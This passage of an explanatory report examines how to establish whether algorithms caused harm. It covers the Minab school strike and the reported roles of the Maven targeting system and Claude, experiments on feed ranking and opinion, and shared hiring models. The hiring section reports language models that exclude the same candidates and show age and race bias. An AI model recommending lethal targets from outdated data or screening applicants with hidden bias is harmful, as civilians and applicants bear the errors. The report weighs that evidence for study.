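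Reviewers also can't restore an option that the machine has removed, as happened with Jonas, and the override rate doesn't count anyone below the cut-off. To test the cut-off, a firm could add a random sample of excluded applicants, unmarked, to the recruiter's pile. If the recruiter approved them as often as the others, the software was removing people the recruiter would have approved.

If the machine made a mistake because its data was missing information, a careful reviewer who sees only that data may repeat the mistake, and so may a second reviewer with the same file.

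### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. O'Connor reported on 26 November in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

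Maven combined radar signals, satellite images and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield. It also proposed which unit should strike a target and how, according to a talk by the Pentagon's chief AI officer described in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Accounts differ on what it did with the school. People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg, as relayed by EconoTimes, that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day, and that some staff trusted Maven too much. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site.

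In March, Albergotti (2026) reported a different explanation in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who build target lists years in advance. They said that the compound was probably already on such a list, and that AI at that time mainly helped to find unknown or moving targets. People would normally have checked the site again in the day or two before the strike.

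According to both accounts, the military was working from outdated information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Albergotti's experts said that planners would have removed the site if anyone had identified it as a school. That makes the outdated record a cause by the counterfactual test. Whether Maven was also a cause depends on what planners would have done without it.

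The strike took place at about 10:45 in the morning, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If planners had already chosen the site for the first morning, removing Maven would have changed nothing. If Maven's recommendation moved the site up from a longer list, then without it the missiles might have come on another day, after a proper check, or when the building was empty. In that case Maven was a cause of the deaths, even though the underlying error was human. Even if its recommendation made no difference, Maven's speed could have contributed to the deaths if planners approved so many targets that they skipped a check they would otherwise have made.

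Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported. Maven included Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus also believes that a person made the final decision. Maven could still have been a cause even if all of these statements are true, since a person also made the final decision when Marta got the job.

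Press reports also conflict on Claude's role. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive part in selecting targets. Project Maven also used Grok, a rival model, for operations against Iran, according to a government legal brief described in Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*. Investigators would therefore need to establish which model, if any, handled this site.

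Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, sets Minab beside earlier mistaken US strikes. People can certainly make such errors unaided. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, with no AI to blame. But that history can't show what happened in Minab. The following records could:

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
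|---|---|
| Would planners have chosen the site without Maven? | The target list and first-day plan as they stood before Maven's recommendations |
| Did Maven affect when the missiles struck? | Its logged output for the site, including any rank or priority, and the plan's later versions |
| Did anyone check the recommendation? | Logs of who opened the file, for how long and with which images, and whether anyone requested the optional vetting of the intelligence |
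| Did reviewers generally question Maven? | How many of that day's recommendations they rejected, and how many planted civilian sites they catch in a realistic exercise |

With the original data and software, investigators could also rerun Maven with the site correctly labelled as a school, and then with the old label but different settings. They would still need the planners' records to know what people did with its output.

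Those records may not exist. Airwars asked the US military about a February 2024 strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An official had said that month that AI helped identify targets for a wave of more than 85 strikes. A military spokesperson first told Airwars that there was no indication of AI in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among them.

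## Measuring what a feed's ranking does to opinions

A platform records every click but not what its users believe. To find out whether a feed changed someone's opinion, researchers have to ask them about it, often weeks later. By then, television and conversations with friends may also have influenced that opinion. The answers can be unreliable, because some people answer carelessly and others try to guess what the researchers want to hear.

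The effects are also small, so experiments need many more people. About 100 people in each of two groups would usually be enough to detect the drop from 43% to 24% in the Google click experiment. If a feed raises the share of people who hold a view from 35% to 40%, the same test needs about 1,500 people in each group.

### Search rankings and votes

The best-known early experiments were on search engines. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that biased search rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, which they called the search engine manipulation effect. Participants read a short introduction to the candidates, said whom they would vote for, used a mock search engine and then chose again. Everyone could open the same pages, but some people saw pages favouring one candidate at the top of the results.

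Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, argues that the headline figures are far too high because of how Epstein and Robertson calculated them. Their measure, "vote manipulation power", is the percentage increase in the number of people who choose whichever candidate their list favoured. In one early experiment with 34 people per group, candidate A's supporters rose from 8 to 22 in the group whose list favoured A, and candidate B's rose from 23 to 24 in the group whose list favoured B. Across both groups, the favoured candidates' supporters rose from 31 to 46, an increase of 48%, but the 15 added supporters were only 22% of the 68 participants.

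Zweig objects that adding the two gains makes no sense, because a search engine can't favour both candidates at once. The measure does have one legitimate use, which is to give the winning margin in a two-way race that starts level. If 10 voters in every 100 switch, 50–50 becomes 60–40, so the winner's support grows by 20% and the margin is 20 points. But only 10% of voters changed their minds, so it would be wrong to say that the ranking swayed 20% of them.

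The most realistic experiment took place in India just before the 2014 election, with 2,150 participants who already knew the three candidates. The number of people supporting the candidate their list favoured rose from 728 to 805, an increase of 10.6%, but the extra 77 people were only 3.6% of the participants. Epstein and Robertson reached their 20% by leaving out people who had moved away from the candidate their list favoured, arguing that a search engine could learn not to show those people a biased list. The 80% figure Epstein has often quoted came from one of many subgroups. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* adds that not all voters use search engines to learn about candidates.

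The India experiment also had no group with a neutral list. An earlier online experiment, in which Americans chose between two Australian politicians they barely knew, A and B, shows why that matters. A list that favoured A moved 25% of its readers to A, a list that favoured B moved 13% to B, and a neutral list moved 6% to A. Compared with the neutral list, each biased list shifted the vote by about 19 percentage points. Without that comparison, A's list would have looked about twice as powerful as B's.

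In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) repeated the experiment with 1,137 people who had no strong opinions on the topics tested. Support for the view that the search results favoured rose by 25.0% on artificial intelligence, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on the origins of homosexuality. On artificial intelligence, that was a rise from 124 to 155 people out of 246.

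An independent test seems at first to contradict them. In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Draws, Tintarev and colleagues showed 364 people with mild views ten search results on a debated topic, such as whether zoos should exist. Five results supported each side, and only their order varied. Most participants changed their opinion at least slightly, but the average change was about the same size however biased the order was.

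That comparison ignored the direction of the change, so it could have missed people moving towards the view ranked first. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, people who saw all the supporting results first moved 0.50 points towards support on a seven-point scale, while those who saw the opposing results first moved 0.17 points towards opposition. The first group also clicked mostly on supporting pages (74%, compared with 32% in the second). Draws and colleagues suggest that people adopt the majority view among the pages they read, rather than giving extra weight to the page at the top.

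*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) reports that a ranking's bias predicted changes of opinion only in trials where the participant clicked on a result. This is weaker evidence than a fully randomised comparison, because participants chose whether to click. If a ranking changes someone's opinion by changing what they read, it has still caused the change.

### Turning the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

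A search lasts minutes, but people can see posts from a feed every day for years. During the 2020 US election campaign, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test the effect of its feeds. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, instead of the usual algorithmic one.

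These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. But over three months their attitudes did not change significantly. The measures included political knowledge and affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other.

A second experiment, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. It had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

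These results are good evidence against large, rapid effects from either change. They are weaker evidence of what the algorithm had done before 2020, because the participants had already been using it. Their friends also kept their usual feeds, and everyone was still writing posts for an audience the algorithm selected. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that a ranking can influence opinions by changing what people choose to post, which an experiment on readers' feeds cannot measure.

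The same paper found a more immediate effect on Twitter, where users felt worse about their political opponents after reading posts chosen by the engagement-based algorithm than after reading posts from a chronological feed. The paper did not establish whether the feeling lasted.

### Turning it on and off on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested what happens when people start using an algorithmic feed and when they stop. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"), so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they paid active US users to keep to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

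Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. Of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 did not. Of the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithmic feed and 626 did not.

The table compares each group that switched with the group that started on the same feed and stayed on it. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show how precisely the experiment measured each effect.

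| View at the end | Stayed chronological | Turned algorithm on | Effect of turning on, in points | Effect of turning off, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Expressed negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |

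Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions on current issues in a conservative direction, while turning it off had no significant effect on those opinions. Neither change detectably affected which party people identified with or their affective polarization.

Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Turning the algorithm on raised the index by 0.12 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary. Turning it off, in a group three times as large, changed the index by only 0.02. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.04, so a small sample cannot explain why the effect did not reverse.

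### Accounts that remain in the feed

The researchers attribute this asymmetry to people following accounts the algorithm shows them and continuing to follow them after they turn it off. Suppose Dana turns on the algorithm in July, sees a post by an activist she has never heard of and follows the account. If she returns to the chronological feed in September, she will still see the activist's posts.

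To see what the algorithm promoted, the researchers asked some participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the algorithmic one. Political activists' share was higher in the algorithmic feed, at 27% compared with 22%. So were the shares of conservative posts (17% compared with 15%) and liberal posts (33% compared with 32%).

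People who turned the algorithm on were also 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account at the end of the study. That difference is only about ten people in a group of 270, which was small because many participants did not share their account names. A separate check supports the finding. The researchers found that if these users returned to the chronological feed, they would see 60% more posts by conservative accounts than people who had never switched. The chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, so this difference suggests that they had followed new conservative accounts.

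The experiment did not follow anyone who, like Dana, had the algorithm turned on and then off. The people who turned it off were already using it when the study began, so the researchers inferred that its effects last by comparing different people. A more direct test would turn the algorithm on for people using the chronological feed, then turn it off again for a random half of them.

The final opinions fit the explanation. People who had just turned the algorithm on ended up close to those who had used it all along: 42.5% and 43.3% on Republican priorities, 25.2% and 23.4% on the Trump investigations, and 40.9% and 41.0% on Zelensky. But the two groups differed in other ways, so the similarity could be partly coincidence.

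### How far the result applies

Gauthier and colleagues measured the effects of turning the algorithm on only in people who had rejected the default feed. These people were slightly older and better educated than those who had kept it, and more likely to use X for news. The random assignment still shows what the algorithm did to them, but other users might react differently. The results held when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not rule out differences they hadn't measured, such as a stronger wish to control what they read.

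The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the algorithmic feed adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and hides some from accounts the user does follow. The result is therefore evidence about X's whole system for choosing posts, compared with a chronological feed. It doesn't show that reordering the same posts, or changing one weight in the formula, would have had a similar effect.

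The size of the effects is also uncertain. The true effect on views of the Trump investigations could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 points. With groups this small, an estimate on that question had to exceed about 4.7 points to be statistically significant, so if the true effect was 3 points, the experiment could have detected it only by overestimating it. The combined index is stronger evidence that some effect exists, because it doesn't depend on picking one question.

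Most of the change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably. Democrats' views hardly changed, even though the conservative share of the political posts they saw rose from 5.4% to 9.3%, compared with a smaller rise from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. How receptive people are may therefore matter more than how much their feed changes.

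X has also changed its software since 2023, including the weights in its scoring formula. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán says the results could be different today for this reason (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). A claim about a later election would need evidence about the version X was using then.

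A conservative shift also does not show that X intended one. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted in the same article, suggests that the shift may be a by-product of promoting posts that attract attention. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed.

It is harder still to tell whether the feed changed a particular person's mind, and the experiment is much weaker evidence of that than of a change in opinion among a group of users. After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, 40.9% of participants expressed negative views of Zelensky, 7.4 points more than on the chronological feed. If those estimates are accurate, at least 18% of the people with negative views would not have held them on the chronological feed, compared with at least 57% in the same calculation for the two identical kettles.

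### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing the order of posts. The researchers used a browser extension to rearrange X's algorithmic feed as people read it. *Science* published the work in 2025.

A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence, and flagged posts that had at least four. During the three days before the intervention, these posts made up about 11% of what participants saw.

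The researchers then ran two experiments side by side for seven days, each with a control group whose feeds stayed the same. In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed, where people could still find them if they scrolled long enough. In the second, with 529 people, it inserted flagged posts that matched the reader's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. The first experiment is the better test of ranking because the second also added posts.

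The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

| Change to the feed | Effect on warmth | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts moved down | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Flagged posts added | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each effect to about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility. Each estimate's confidence interval only just excludes zero, but the estimates are more convincing together because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects in separate groups. Short surveys within the feed gave similar results. They also showed changes in anger and sadness, which had faded by the final survey.

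Most participants (74.2%) said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. This makes it less likely that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also means that asking users is a poor way to find out whether a feed influenced them.

Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarization on the same platform, but they tested the effect of turning on X's algorithm, which changes the mix of many kinds of posts at once and adds more entertainment. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility. The Piccardi experiment shows that a platform could change how its users feel about political opponents by reranking the feed, but not how much X's own ranking had done so. The only later survey came one day after the experiment ended, so it's unclear how long the change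 in warmth lasted.

### What a null result rules out

An algorithm can influence opinions even if turning it off doesn't change them. In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on changed the opinions of at least some users, but the switch-off half found no effect. Guess and colleagues also found no effect on opinions when they switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram.

The two halves involve different comparisons. Turning the algorithm off compares what happens when people who have already used it stop with what happens when they continue. To find out whether it shaped their present opinions, researchers would need to know what those people would think if they had never used it. The answers can differ if people who stop using the algorithm keep the accounts they followed or the opinions they formed while using it.

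The result on X does not prove that Facebook's algorithm had changed opinions before 2020. Guess and colleagues had no group that turned the algorithm on for the first time, so their finding is consistent with both a lasting earlier influence and no influence. Meta could fairly cite their finding as evidence that switching to a chronological feed for three months would not have changed users' attitudes much.

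Several experiments could help to separate these explanations:

- Assign new users a feed at random from their first day, before the algorithm has influenced whom they follow.
- Turn the algorithm off and, for a random half of the group, also hide accounts that the user first found through it. If those accounts sustain the effect, opinions should change more in that half.
- Pay a random group to leave the platform altogether, which removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking.

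Gauthier and colleagues cite two experiments in which people left Facebook. In the first, from 2018, leaving reduced political polarization. In the second, from 2020, it reduced reported support for Trump, though not by enough to meet the researchers' own standard of significance. Both results fit the idea that the accounts people follow matter. But leaving Facebook removes friends' posts, groups and advertisements as well as the ranking, so neither experiment can show how much of the change came from the ranking.

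## Checking whether many separate decisions come from one ranking

The feed experiments worked by comparing people who saw different rankings. When many employers screen applicants with the same software, there may be no differently screened group to compare them with. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for cases where many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a region that grows a single crop. In hiring, the fear is systemic rejection, in which a person is turned down by every employer they apply to.

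### How strangers come to make the same choice

Employers who have never communicated can still use the same model. Among the pymetrics models that Bommasani and colleagues studied, 42 screened applicants for more than one company, which linked 142 pairs of employers. Someone who applied to both employers in a pair, for positions screened by the same model, got the same score twice and probably thought they had two chances.

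Different models can also draw on the same information. Applicants to pymetrics positions play 12 or 16 games, 12 of which are the same for every position. The company reuses the results for any application in the next 330 days, so if someone plays badly because of a fever, those results are used in all their pymetrics applications during that time.

Even models from competing companies can agree, because their developers often train them on similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, and warned that employers who use them could systematically screen out the same applicants. The ACES agents' repeated choice of certain products suggests that shoppers who delegate to the same model can also end up buying the same products.

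Separate decisions can match without machine learning. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the pymetrics study, points out in Smith's *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026) that if ten employers all require a degree, they will all reject the same people for lacking one.

### The independence test

An investigator can test for a link by comparing how often outcomes coincide with how often they would if the decisions were independent. Suppose two employers each reject 40% of applicants. If they decide independently, both will reject 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the people who apply to both. If they use the same model and cut-off, they will reject the same 40%. If both reject 30%, the investigator can conclude that something links their decisions, but can't tell from this figure what the link is.

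The pymetrics records cover December 2018 to December 2022 and contain 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. If every decision were independent and every position rejected the average 41.8% of applications, the share of ten-time applicants with ten rejections would be

0.418¹⁰ ≈ 0.00016, or 0.016%

That is about one person in 6,100. Bommasani and colleagues found 4%, about 250 times as many.

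| Positions applied to | People | Rejected everywhere, simple calculation | Rejected everywhere, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35,712 | 3.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 522 | 0.016% | 4% |

The figure for four applications is much more reliable than the more striking figure for ten, because it represents about 3,600 people rather than about 21. Most people in the records (84%) applied only once, so their results provide no evidence about systemic rejection.

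The simple calculation ignores differences between positions. Suppose half of all applicants apply only to positions that reject 60% of people, and the other half only to positions that reject 23.6%. The average rejection rate is still 41.8%, but 0.3% of people who apply ten times would be rejected every time, about 19 times the share the simple calculation gives, even though every decision is independent.

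Bommasani and colleagues' own baseline allows for this. For each applicant, they multiply the rejection rates of the positions that person chose, and then average the results:

baseline = average over applicants of (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ)

Here k is the number of applications and each r is the share of applicants that one position rejects. If Ana applied to firms X, Y and Z, her part of the baseline is the chance that all three would reject if each considered a different person, picked at random from its own applicants. Observed systemic rejection was significantly above this baseline for every number of applications. It fell as people applied to more positions, but more slowly than it would if the decisions were independent.

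### Group differences that disappear in the total

A shared vendor can also affect the same racial group at many employers. US regulators compare how often a selection process passes each group. They call it adverse impact when one group's rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation.

Pymetrics passed this test when all positions were combined. It recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people, so the lowest rate was 90% of the highest. The vendor's researchers had published a similar result.

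Combining results across jobs can hide racial differences within each job. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of software that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each kind of job. The software recommends 80 Black and 70 white applicants for the warehouse, and 40 Black and 60 white applicants for finance. The recommendation rate for Black applicants is then 92% of the rate for white applicants overall, which passes, but only 67% in finance, which fails.

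When Bommasani and colleagues tested positions separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, and against Asian applicants in 47 of 883. The 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people, and the 47 received 14.7% of those from Asian people. Stanford HAI describes these percentages as shares of applicants, but the shares of applicants who applied to at least one such position were higher, at 30.7% and 18.5%. If applications from Black and Asian people had passed at the same rate as those from the most-recommended group, about 11,500 more from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have passed.

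About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the true totals are probably higher. Adverse impact alone doesn't make a process illegal. These figures also don't show why the games produced different results. Bana guesses that the behaviour the games measure acts as a proxy for race.

### Whether the shared vendor caused the rejections

Bana told Smith, "There is no causal evidence in our paper." Nobody has observed what would happen if the same people applied to the same employers but each employer used an unrelated vendor. Anyone who blames a supplier of hiring software for a long run of rejections faces the same problem, including the plaintiff in the US case Mobley v. Workday.

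Rejections can also coincide because applicants differ in ways that every employer would notice. Suppose one applicant in ten makes a poor impression everywhere and has a 91% chance of rejection each time, while everyone else has a 36% chance. This gives about the same average rejection rate as the pymetrics data. Even if employers decided independently, 3.9% of people who applied to ten of them would be rejected by all ten, almost exactly the share that Bommasani and colleagues found. They had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not check this explanation directly.

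People who have been rejected may apply to more employers, which can make repeated rejections more common than the independence baseline predicts, even when employers decide independently. Suppose two employers decide independently and each rejects half its applicants, but people apply to the second only after the first rejects them. Half of those who apply to both will be rejected twice, while the baseline predicts a quarter.

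The clearest evidence of a cause comes from models that several employers share. If two employers use the same model and the same stored game results, an applicant gets the same score from both, regardless of how good they are. But very few people applied to two such employers, so shared models explain little of the overall pattern.

Bommasani and colleagues got broader evidence from a simulation. They had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, most of which had never scored them. Even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But if ten of the models were picked at random, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that all ten would reject that applicant.

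Since nobody applies for every kind of job, the researchers also limited each person to more plausible positions. If Ana applied for job X, and somebody else applied for both X and Y, the researchers added the model for Y to Ana's list. These lists averaged 145 models. They randomly picked models from each list and counted how many it took for the systemic rejection rate to fall below 0.1%. It took 25, compared with 10 under their independence baseline and 8 under the simple calculation.

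People continuing to apply after rejection can't explain this gap, because the simulation assigned positions without regard to earlier rejections. Poor choices of job are unlikely to be the whole explanation either. But every model in the simulation came from pymetrics, so it can't show whether other vendors would have rejected the same people.

For a comparison with other employers, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 companies, which screened them with various mixtures of people and software. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name, race, gender and several other features as coming from one person, and counted how often no employer replied:

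| Applications | Independence predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Overall, the results fit independence. Bommasani and colleagues suggest the excess in their own data may therefore be distinctive of centralised screening by algorithm, but the comparison is weak evidence for this. Kline and colleagues assigned characteristics at random and designed the applications to be about equally attractive. The invented applicants therefore had no lasting strengths or weaknesses for every employer to notice. The rest of the résumé could also change between applications, so the outcomes might have looked independent even if all 108 companies had used the same software.

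The pymetrics records show that rejections cluster, and the shared models and stored game results make it likely that the vendor caused some of the clustering. It is still unknown how much would remain if employers used ten unrelated vendors. A group of employers could find out by sending each application to one of several vendors at random, then comparing rejections among applicants who got the same vendor every time with rejections among those who got different ones. Letting a random sample of applicants replay the games before each application would show how much of the clustering comes from reusing the results of one unrepresentative session.

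### Keeping the qualifications the same

An experiment can separate shared bias from a shared view of who is better qualified. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten language models from ten developers a job vacancy and two invented candidates, and asked which candidate to interview. They then changed one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age, without changing the qualifications. They covered 76 occupations and repeated each choice 20 times, listing each candidate first in half of the repeats.

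The researchers counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. If each model independently had an even chance of favouring either candidate, this would happen in about 1% of cases. It happened in 5.6% of cases before post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, and in 17.3% afterwards.

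Most of the extra agreement probably came from qualifications. A candidate's fit with the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the basic models' choices and 16.5% after post-training. Agreement unrelated to demographic details also grew much more than agreement in bias. An employer might reasonably welcome more agreement about qualifications, even though it leaves weaker candidates with fewer chances.

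Age also affected the results. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of the older versions of candidates and 14.5% of the younger versions. The qualifications were identical, so at least 28% of the exclusions of older versions depended on the graduation date. An audit of one model would have shown a bias against older people, but not how often other models would reject the same person.

The models were fairly small and chose between two short profiles, so the percentages may not apply to commercial hiring software. The test design would also work on that software if the tester could submit the same altered applications to several vendors.

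### How much agreement is too much

Bommasani and colleagues' baseline accounts for some positions being stricter than others, but not for some applicants being weaker than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much such an omission can matter. It analyses the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The models agreed far more than predicted by a baseline that assumed independent answers and allowed only for each model's overall accuracy. When the baseline also allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

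Allowing for difficulty can also hide a real monoculture. In another test, Jo and colleagues trained 57 models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to make similar mistakes. When the researchers analysed only these forty, the models' agreement looked like chance, because the analysis treated the cases they all got wrong as difficult. Adding other kinds of model, which got some of those cases right, revealed the shared mistakes.

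Records from a single hiring vendor have the same limitation. If the vendor's models always reject an applicant, that person could be a poor candidate or a good one the models consistently misjudge. An investigator needs decisions from other vendors, or evidence of how such applicants perform when somebody hires them, to tell which.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. An analyst who tries several baselines and reports only the most convenient one can therefore seem to find a monoculture or rule one out. The paper advises analysts to justify their baseline from what they know about the decisions, then check whether their conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines.

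People also agree more often than they would if their decisions were independent. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compared machine-learning models with board-certified dermatologists and found that the dermatologists' outcomes were even more alike. Replacing a shared model with human experts therefore wouldn't necessarily produce more varied decisions.

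### Whether a shared ranking leaves more people without jobs

Even if a shared ranking makes employers reject the same people, it may not leave more people without jobs. Hedden and Raghavan argued in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (April 2026) that critics overlook how the pool of candidates changes as firms hire.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one person, and a shared algorithm ranks Marta first, Jonas second and Ines third. The first firm hires Marta, so the second hires Jonas, whom the first firm rejected. If the second firm had used its own algorithm and ranked Ines above Jonas, it would have hired Ines. Whether or not the firms share an algorithm, two people get jobs and one doesn't, and if the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out.

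Hedden and Raghavan recognise an exception. If every firm hires everyone above a fixed score, separate algorithms will get more people hired, but only because the firms will then offer more jobs.

Their main argument concerns firms that hire directly from a complete ranking. Screening by pymetrics is closer to the exception, because it uses a fixed cutoff of 0.5. An applicant who scores 0.45 is still below the cutoff after better candidates have found jobs, and so doesn't move up as Jonas did. An employer that ran short of recommended applicants might consider lower scores, but the average position has about 1,400 recommended applicants. If employers used different vendors, more people would probably pass at least one screening. But if the number of jobs stayed the same, anyone hired as a result would take a job that someone else would have got.

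The distinction matters when deciding what a rejected applicant can prove. In the example, Ines would have got a job if the second firm had used its own algorithm, so the shared ranking left her without one. But it also got Jonas his job, so her case doesn't show that monoculture raised unemployment.

Hedden and Raghavan also question whether a shared algorithm is more likely to exclude an entire racial or other social group. If every algorithm ranked some group last, using one of them everywhere could exclude that whole group, while a mixture might leave its members some chance. If no algorithm did so, a shared one could not exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could through an unlucky combination of rankings. The answer depends on how the algorithms are biased, which is a reason to test them rather than assume that a mixture is safer.

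Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared ranking wastes information. Several imperfect algorithms can together identify good candidates that any one of them would miss. A shared algorithm can also keep underrating a certain kind of person, because no firm hires such people and discovers the mistake. In their simulations, firms with separate sources of information hired better workers than firms that shared one source of the same quality. Pooling all the information into one shared ranking produced the best hires, although they are unsure whether this would be practical.

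### When many people delegate to one model

Only one person can get a particular job, but any number of people can watch the same film, so everyone's AI agent could choose it. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) studied how agents affect distinctiveness (how much a person's choices differ from other people's) and diversity (how varied one person's choices are).

Their field study drew on more than 110,000 real choices by 1,000 US Facebook users. For each user, GPT-4o chose between pages in up to 50 pairs, all of which the user already followed. A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalised one received the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. The researchers compared both with a random pick from each pair.

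In the experiment, 348 people made 12,097 choices from lists of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. GPT-5-mini then chose the same number of items from the same lists, either with or without being given a summary of the person's past conversations with ChatGPT. This time the comparison was between the model's choices and the people's own.

The table gives each agent's effect in standard deviations. Psychological diversity measures how much the personalities of a page's typical followers varied in the field study, and how much the items differed in the experiment.

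| Study and agent | Distinctiveness | Diversity of topics | Psychological diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field study, generic | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| Field study, personalised | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Experiment, generic | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Experiment, personalised | +0.74 | no significant change | −0.18 |

The paper's subtitle says that agents reduce both distinctiveness and diversity. The field study mostly supports this, though the effects were small. In the experiment, neither agent reduced both. The generic agent's choices were far more conventional than people's own but somewhat more varied. The personalised agent's choices were more unusual than people's own and, by one measure, less varied. Distinctiveness and diversity fell more when agents chose items one at a time than when they chose them all at once.

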